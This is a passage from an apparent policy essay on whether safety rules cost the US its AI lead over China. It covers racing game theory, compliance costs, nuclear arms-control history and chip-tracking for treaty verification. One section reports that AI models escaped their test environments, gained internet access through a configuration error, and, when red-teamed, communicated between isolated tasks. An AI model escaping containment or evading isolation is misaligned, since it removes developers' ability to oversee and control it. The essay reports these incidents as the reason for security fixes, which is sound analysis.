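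*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and his co-authors, also differs from the simpler model in *Racing to the Precipice* on close races. The simpler model finds the most danger when two teams are level, whereas Stafford and his co-authors find that the most dangerous rival can be one that is very hostile and slightly behind. Similarly, a football team that is one goal down near the end sends its goalkeeper forward to attack, a risk it wouldn't take if the score were level and wouldn't bother with if it were five goals down.

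China could have reason to gamble, since it is only months behind and may fear American domination. American export controls could then do harm by keeping China close behind without putting it out of the race. But this effect depends on strong hostility. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't gamble, and the risk rises when it catches up.

### Two games with the same moves

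Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. People who expect a race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same set of rules can produce either game.

In one model, each of two countries develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by taking resources away from safety. The first to get AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose an amount *c*, which covers dangers such as accidents, misuse and war.

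Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating a reckless one. In each pair of numbers below, the American result comes first. When the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| Shared cost 10 | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US speeds up** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

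The United States does better by speeding up whatever China does, and so does China. They both end up with 50, although they could have had 60. When the shared cost is 30, they are in an assurance game:

| Shared cost 30 | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US speeds up** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now the United States does best by matching China's choice. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that China will too.

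As Katzke and Futerman point out, inspections don't change the payoffs, so in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma both countries would still speed up. Deterring them would take a penalty of more than 10 points. In the assurance game, inspections could be enough, because the countries lack only confidence in each other.

According to Abraham and colleagues, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. This product is what a country gains by speeding up alone, before subtracting the shared cost. Here it is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so the condition holds when *c* is 10 but not when *c* is 30.

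In this formula, the result depends heavily on how much precautions slow a country down. Suppose careful countries lose very little speed, and their chance of winning is 45 percent instead of 25. The gain from speeding up alone then falls to 4, and the countries are in an assurance game even if the shared loss is only 10. People who say that rivalry makes restraint irrational are therefore assuming that precautions slow a country down substantially.

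The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that both governments see the same danger. If Washington thought the shared loss was 30 and Beijing thought it was 10, Beijing would speed up anyway, and Washington would follow. The second is that the full loss counts as soon as one country speeds up, so a second reckless project adds no danger. If a second project doubled the loss in the second table, two racing countries would each get nothing, while a country that held back alone would still get 10. The United States should then hold back whatever China did, which is close to what supporters of strong domestic rules believe.

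Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Caution is then easier to sustain if AGI is far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, each country sticks to one pace, and there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round. For caution to hold, careful development has to be worth only about 1 point more per round than being the only one to speed up. If the chance of AGI is 50 percent, it has to be worth 10 points more. But companies often earn more by releasing products sooner. Careful development would then be worth less than speeding up in every round, and the condition would fail. Accidents that scared customers away would help restore it.

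### What rules cost in time and money

Laws that require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents mainly take up staff time. If such laws made each of ten frontier developers hire 50 people at $500,000 a year, the total would be $250 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. An expense that small wouldn't give China the lead. Compliance would be a heavier burden on a startup with 50 employees, which is why many bills cover only the largest developers.

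Complying with conflicting laws costs companies more than complying with any one of them. By July 2026, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most bills never pass, and many of these cover topics such as chatbots and hiring, so the number is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. But it helps explain why companies ask for a single federal law.

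The wider evidence comes mostly from environmental rules. Abiri cites a review of that research by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that regulation could encourage cleaner technology. This is mildly reassuring about AI, but a country racing for a decisive advantage might not get the chance to make up a few months' delay, as a factory can when it falls behind a foreign competitor.

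Reviews before release take time. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said it would take part in the voluntary 30-day reviews within days of the executive order of June 2026. It evidently considered the delay acceptable. But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished the detailed framework in August and still hadn't published it in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily check how much delay the reviews involved.

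Rules that stop training could cost far more. Until 2026 there was little direct evidence about them, because leading developers hardly ever stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models the company meant to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run somewhat longer. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests that summer and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

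OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and its internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its work had stopped for that long while Chinese developers carried on, it would have lost about a fifth of a four-month lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, since researchers could plan experiments, fix software and work on other models in the meantime. The financial cost is harder to judge. At about $2 an hour for each chip, 100,000 H100s cost nearly $5 million a day, so leaving that many idle for 11 days would waste about $53 million, but a company with customers waiting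 can use some of the chips to serve them.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents escaped from sealed environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then moved its training into offline environments, as it explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

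Some of these repairs probably also protect the American lead, since foreign hackers might have used the same flaws to break in. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said they hadn't verified that the company had fixed them.

These pauses don't show how far a compulsory pause would set a company back. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to stop and when its systems were safe enough to start again. A regulator might take much longer to be satisfied. But OpenAI stopped while its American competitors were free to continue, whereas a law could make them all stop at once. Still, a leading company gave up 25 days in about two months, so a few days of paperwork seems unlikely to ruin it.

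### How leads disappear

A country can also lose its lead while its developers work at full speed. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students had published their own copy by August. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later China's DeepSeek published R1 and explained how it had trained the model. R1 did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests.

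Leaks and theft can be faster. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public website about a week after the company offered it to approved researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers over roughly a year, while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Stolen designs take time to use, but stealing a finished model's weights gives the thief the model immediately.

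Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and Ord drew a similar conclusion from the atomic bomb. If they are right, a country that saves a month by skipping a security rule could lose several months of its lead through one theft.

A rival can't start distilling an American model until it has access to it, so delaying a release by a month also delays this kind of copying by a month. The delay doesn't slow a rival that makes its own discoveries or steals the model before release.

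### A 30-day review and a four-month lead

Suppose the United States is four months ahead of China, and a law requires the government to review each new frontier model for 30 days before release. If only one model is reviewed and everyone at the company stops work during the review, the lead falls to three months. It then stops falling because the company returns to its old pace.

But nobody has to stop work. The company has already trained the model, and its researchers can use it to help build the next one, so they stay four months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. American customers get the model a month later, so their advantage over Chinese customers falls to three months. The delay could matter a lot for a model that finds flaws in hospital software, but it doesn't shrink the company's lead in the race to build AGI.

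When the law applies to every release, the company loses another month each time only if development stops during the review. Suppose the company normally finishes a new model every six months. Stopping for each review makes it seven months, while the Chinese developer continues at its old pace. A four-month lead then shrinks by a month with every model and is gone after the fourth, a little over two years later. If work continues during the reviews, each release is a month late, but the delays don't accumulate.

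| What happens during each review | Lead after one model | Lead after four models |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues: lead inside the labs | 4 months | 4 months |
| Development continues: lead in released products | 3 months | 3 months |
| Development stops | 3 months | None |
| Development stops, and the rival only copies released models | 4 months | 4 months |

The last row is an extreme case, since Chinese companies also do their own research. The first row is a little too optimistic, because companies earn money from released models and learn from how people use them, so delaying a release slows later work somewhat. The delay would be shorter if the review took less than 30 days or ran alongside the company's own final tests.

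The review does little to reduce the lead, largely because it doesn't restrict development, but that is also its main weakness. The break-ins of July 2026 happened during tests inside the companies, when a review of this kind might not yet have begun. A rule that covered dangerous training and internal use could prevent more accidents, but its effect on the lead would be much closer to that in the row where development stops. Congress could limit that effect by requiring a stop only after a serious incident or a failed test, instead of before every model.

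### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

Companies have sometimes given up some of their lead for safety. OpenAI took almost nine months to publish the full version of GPT-2. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent part of the next seven months testing it and making it safer before release. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and later said it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

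OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic ended its restraint the following March by releasing Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the models already public had narrowed. By 2025, as Brundage complained, outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model. This is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, since the runner-up was now close behind. But the runner-up was usually another American company, so the lead over China did little to relieve the pressure to release quickly.

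OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an exception, because the company stopped even with competitors close behind. But it stopped after its own models had broken out of their test environments, and there is little sign that it did so because it had a comfortable lead. An accident can evidently make a company slow down when a lead hasn't. Waiting for an accident isn't a good plan for superintelligence, though, because we might not recover from the first serious one.

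Governments have also used a lead for purposes other than safety. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, he accepted a smaller American advantage in return for sales and a share of the revenue. During its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States kept its bombs under civilian control and offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, but it also went on building more bombs. President Kennedy did not order permissive action links, which guard against unauthorized use, for nuclear weapons in Europe until 1962, 13 years after the monopoly ended.

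## What nuclear arms control shows about agreements between rivals

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the world accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused. Four decades later, Soviet crews were destroying missiles while American inspectors watched. Advocates of agreed limits on AI would like to reach that stage much faster, so it matters why the 1946 offer failed and what changed afterward.

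### An authority that would own the mines

Physicists had wanted international control of the atomic bomb since before it worked. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed this to President Roosevelt in 1944 and thought he had made a good impression. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he had mainly raised concerns that he might be a security risk.

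Officials took the idea more seriously after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, which asked a board of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known physicist. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed a United Nations agency called the Atomic Development Authority.

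The consultants didn't believe that inspectors alone could enforce a ban. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. The consultants wanted to make such guesses unnecessary by giving one body a monopoly on everything dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the authority these tasks:

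- It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries.
- It would own and operate every plant that could make bomb material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
- It would lease "denatured" nuclear fuel, supposedly useless for bombs, to countries with licensed research reactors and eventually power stations.
- It would study atomic explosives itself, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb.

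Under these rules, an unauthorized uranium mine would be illegal whatever its owner intended. The consultants thought it much easier to spot "an operation that should not be going on at all" than to detect illegal activity at a permitted one. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

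Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan had a technical flaw, because truly denatured fuel isn't possible. An AI treaty that let anyone use powerful models with built-in safeguards could have the same flaw if users could remove the safeguards. Proposals for a single international AI laboratory resemble the nuclear plan, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, explicitly revive it.

### Who would go first

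President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress found acceptable, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed several of them. He left more of the mining to private companies and wanted to stop any country from vetoing the punishment of violators. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of June 14, proposed that control come first and disarmament last. In outline:

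1. Countries agree on a charter for the authority and on penalties for breaking the rules.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and brings them under its control.
3. It takes charge of the dangerous plants, and the whole system starts to work.
4. The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has, and the authority receives full information on how to produce atomic energy.

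The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was "adequate," and Baruch left the timetable to be settled in the charter. The United States could therefore have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then left the agreement with its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto." Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the plan to an unfair card game. In his comparison, the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

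Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Like the American plan, Gromyko's put the first big risk on the other side, since the Americans would have had to give up their bombs relying on a Soviet promise.

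Baruch then spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so he had little room to compromise. People drafting AI treaties could make the same mistake by arguing over voting rules instead of what each country would do after a violation.

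### Why Moscow refused

Stalin had good reasons to dislike the American plan. Inspectors looking for uranium would have identified targets for American bombers. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers expected the United States to control the new authority in practice. Foreign inspectors could also have threatened Stalin's control of a closed society.

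Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted a fairer plan either. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he had been fully committed to his own bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

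American support was weak too. The army was too small to defend Europe without the bomb, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and none voted against it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

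Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty. That is true but too general, since the American and Soviet governments both later let in foreign inspectors. But in 1946 the Soviets would have had to do so while the United States had the bomb and they didn't.

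Hatz cites a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that proposals locking in one country's technological advantage won't look fair to its rivals. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who would offer China a deal once American victory was certain. China would then be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946 and might respond the same way.

After the talks failed, the number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Some Americans wanted to use force while the United States still had an atomic monopoly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The American government never made that threat, partly because the public was tired of war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on a milder version of it.

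### The agreements after Cuba

In October 1962 the Americans discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks both governments feared they were about to fight a nuclear war. They signed two agreements the following summer and several more over the next three decades.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing | Operators exchanged test messages every hour |
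| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, seismometers and satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons in any country that hadn't tested one before 1967 | International inspectors audit nuclear material |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Spy satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct |
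| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses, at first to two sites per country with 100 interceptors each | Spy satellites |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases, destruction sites and factory gates |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers per country | Twelve kinds of inspection, and shared data from missile tests |

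The hotline was easy to accept because neither country had to give anything up. During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages had taken about 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. The two governments used the new teletype link during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. A hotline for AI accidents would likewise require no concessions from either country.

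The test ban owed a lot to public fear of fallout. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times its predicted force and scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all tests, but the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. So they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Both countries conducted most of their nuclear tests after signing, nearly all of them underground.

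Kennedy had worried that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that, though they disagreed about almost everything else, and Moscow was especially keen to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise from the existing nuclear-armed states to negotiate about disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

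The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked far from perfectly, but nuclear weapons have spread less than Kennedy feared. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Iraq ran a secret program in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, so governments later wrote stronger inspection rules. Even so, the history suggests that Washington and Beijing might agree to keep a dangerous kind of AI away from everyone else well before they agree to limit their own.

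SALT I and the ABM Treaty became possible once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. By then the Soviets had roughly caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave them permanently behind. In the ABM Treaty, the two governments promised to leave their own people mostly undefended against missiles, because a country with a good defense might think it could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. Its rival would then build more missiles to overwhelm the defense, and both would spend a fortune without becoming safer.

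SALT I had a large loophole because it counted launchers instead of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing within the limits. Compute caps on AI have the same weakness if developers keep finding ways to do more with each operation.

The INF Treaty was more ambitious. The Soviets had aimed a new generation of mobile missiles at Western Europe, and in 1983 NATO began deploying American missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to remove the threat from the American missiles and spend less on weapons. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

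The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one would prove cheating, as finding a single secret mine would have under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. But one legal Soviet missile closely resembled a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the missile factory for years and checked what left it. A study by Hickey, also in Hatz's review, draws on this case to argue that an AI treaty would work better if inspectors could easily tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

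START I cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces as the Cold War was ending. Both countries had economic reasons to spend less on these forces, and their officials already had some experience with inspections. American crews chopped up old bombers and left the pieces outside for Soviet satellites to photograph.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper than SALT I. It banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

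Governments accepted this partly because they thought little was at stake. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, on advice that the United States didn't need germ weapons when it had nuclear ones. Checking compliance would have been hard in any case, since the same fermenter can produce vaccines or weapons.

The Soviets wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating and expanded their own program after signing. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

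The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for AI, because a dangerous training run, like a weapons laboratory, can look very similar to a legitimate one from outside. The convention may have made it more shameful for countries to own biological weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet program. A government that kept a promise nobody could check could end up worse off than with no treaty, because it would have given up the technology while its rival developed it in secret. This argument applies less to treaties with inspectors.

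### The end of New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, among other limits, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to check compliance. Inspectors could choose a missile, have the hosts open it, and count the covered warheads without seeing how they worked. This was an unusually good answer to the problem of 1946, because inspectors learned the number they needed and little else.

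Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, though he said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States stopped sharing most of its own data in response. Satellites could still be used to count silos, but not the warheads on each missile. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, and it ended in February 2026 with no replacement.

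The inspections had worked, but they stopped because of an unrelated war. A crisis over Taiwan could stop AI inspections too. China already declined to continue nuclear talks after a meeting in November 2023 because of American arms sales to the island, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. On November 19, 2026, he, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," but their statement set out no steps toward limits. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first used that sentence in 1985, and the five official nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

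China has long maintained that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi left this demand out of his published remarks. That could be a small concession or good manners toward his guests. Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will get rid of 2,000 weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, he said after the summit that he loved the concept of limits, but that giving up half of an arsenal was "hard to do psychologically."

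China has a little over 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Its reluctance to accept limits makes sense, because a freeze would leave it far behind the United States and Russia for good, as SALT I would have left the Soviets if they had signed it ten years earlier. An equal limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, so the limit would restrain only the other two countries.

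According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. This suggests China will talk about avoiding accidents while it catches up. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

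### What carries over to AI

The successful treaties had several advantages. The rivals were often close to equal, both had been frightened, satellites and inspectors could count the weapons, and only a few governments had to agree. An AI agreement would have some of these advantages in part.

Rivals may not need to be equal to reach some agreements. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they agreed on the test ban in 1963, but the Soviets could already do terrible damage, and they could keep testing underground. The two countries could not agree to limit the weapons themselves until they were more evenly matched. China's best AI models are only months behind America's, but its developers have far fewer chips. China might therefore accept a limit on what models can do more readily than one that froze each country's share of the world's compute.

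Nuclear powers could also have enough weapons. Once a country can survive a surprise attack and still destroy its attacker, another thousand warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, and this may be the hardest difference for treaty drafters to address. A government that had agreed to stop at some level of AI would always have a reason to go slightly further, unless it feared losing control.

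Fear doesn't reliably lead to cooperation either. Hiroshima made international control a serious idea in Washington, but it made Stalin speed up his bomb project. The Cuban missile crisis did lead to cooperation, because both governments could see that they might have been destroyed. Several of the works Hatz reviews point out that there is no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Beijing, they pressed Chinese companies to match it, which is much closer to Stalin's response than to Kennedy's.

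AI models are also harder to count than missiles. A missile silo is fixed in place and has one purpose, whereas a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and much of the case for verification depends on how well inspectors could track them. Some researchers in Hatz's review suggest avoiding the problem by banning a few specific military uses that both sides dislike, and by relying on openness and shared norms where inspection won't work. The Biological Weapons Convention is a reason to expect little from such norms.

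Few companies can build frontier AI, but they are private and sell it commercially. Nuclear arms control did not have to overcome commercial demand for warheads. In the 1940s the economic value of atomic energy was unclear, so the international authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report could have taken over the industry with little disruption. An equivalent authority for AI would take over some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

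Some differences from the nuclear case make an agreement on AI easier. The great powers know much more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and AI research is far less secret than bomb research was. China and the United States also trade heavily, so each has more to lose from a complete break in relations than the Cold War rivals did.

Hatz answers critics of the nuclear comparison by arguing that we can also learn from where the comparison fails. Her example is an "IAEA for AI," named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Proposals for one are common, but most of the studies she reviews stress the model's limits, because the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules and AI is much harder to monitor than uranium.

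Her reply is a good defense of studying the history, but it helps treaty advocates less, because a list of nuclear policies that won't work for AI doesn't identify one that will. She also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so people who think the comparison is worthless were unlikely to be among her 43.

### Whether the treaties changed anything

A more basic objection is that arms control treaties mostly record limits that governments already wanted. The superpowers stopped testing in the air but went on testing underground. SALT I froze launchers at about the numbers each country had built or was building. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a convention banning them, and the Soviets, who wanted to keep theirs, ignored the convention. If this pattern holds generally, governments will easily agree to an AI treaty only when they would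 accept its limits without one.

The objection explains some of the treaties well but not the INF Treaty, under which the Soviets destroyed hundreds of modern missiles they had spent a decade deploying. It also doesn't fit South Korea, which was secretly working toward a bomb in the early 1970s and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under heavy American pressure.

The objection also leaves out the possibility that a government wants a limit only if its rival accepts the same one. Neither superpower would have given up missile defenses while the other was building them. The ABM Treaty gave each side a reason to think the other would stop too, much as an agreement would in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Such a treaty is useful even though both sides wanted the result from the start. But it wouldn't work on a government that wanted to build superintelligence whatever anyone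 else did, as Stalin did with the bomb.

The end of New START will test the objection. Russia and the United States can both add warheads to their existing missiles fairly quickly. If they stay near 1,550 warheads for years without a treaty, they probably didn't want more anyway. If they go well above that number, the treaty was holding them back. China's buildup will make the result harder to interpret, because the United States may want more warheads to deter a second rival, and Russia may then want more to keep up.

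## Whether limits on AI could be verified

According to MIRI's summary of its own research, governments checking an agreement on AI would want to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Counting the chips would not show inspectors how they were being used, so it would accomplish less than counting missiles, which was most of a nuclear inspector's job.

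Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was cautiously optimistic. He thought the main problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had solved, if two things happened first. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early and strengthen it later. Nuclear inspections developed this way, starting with research reactors and taking decades to reach secret sites. Later work has clarified both tasks, but neither is complete.

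### Why proposals count chips

Hatz found in her review that plans to control AI's inputs tend to treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. Nobody can count the copies of an algorithm or a training dataset, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of physical chips, which very few companies can make.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialized packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex.

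The comparison with uranium has limits. Companies all over the world use AI chips for ordinary business, so an agreement couldn't treat possession of them as evidence of a violation. The supply chain also runs mostly through the United States and friendly countries, which can easily count the chips they sell to China. But the more chips China makes for itself, the more an agreement would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out consumer graphics chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the best of these are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

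### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record every new AI chip at the factory and track it to a data center that inspectors can visit. This should work well for new chips because few factories make them. Thieves or smugglers could still divert some chips on the way, and small losses would matter more if cheating required fewer chips.

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the building that houses the chips may not be, and Epoch AI's catalog of the largest data centers covers only about 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a determined search would still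 leave about a million chips unaccounted for, though these would presumably belong to many owners.

Satellites can find large data centers mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and turn it into heat, so a fairly small building needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This equipment stands out on a building that size, since only 3 percent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

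The 10-megawatt limit comes from one piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

Electricity records can narrow the search for data centers, which use about the same amount of power all day, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has at least 137 of these cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the electricity company's help to see the records, and a state that was cheating could refuse it.

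All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government made a serious effort to do so, outsiders couldn't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The standard nuclear safeguards failed to reveal secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. According to Baker, though, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under those safeguards. Even under the stronger rules that followed, inspectors have relied on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. AI inspectors would probably need the same help, and a government accused on the basis of an American tip could say that the Americans made it up.

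### Finding out what the chips are doing

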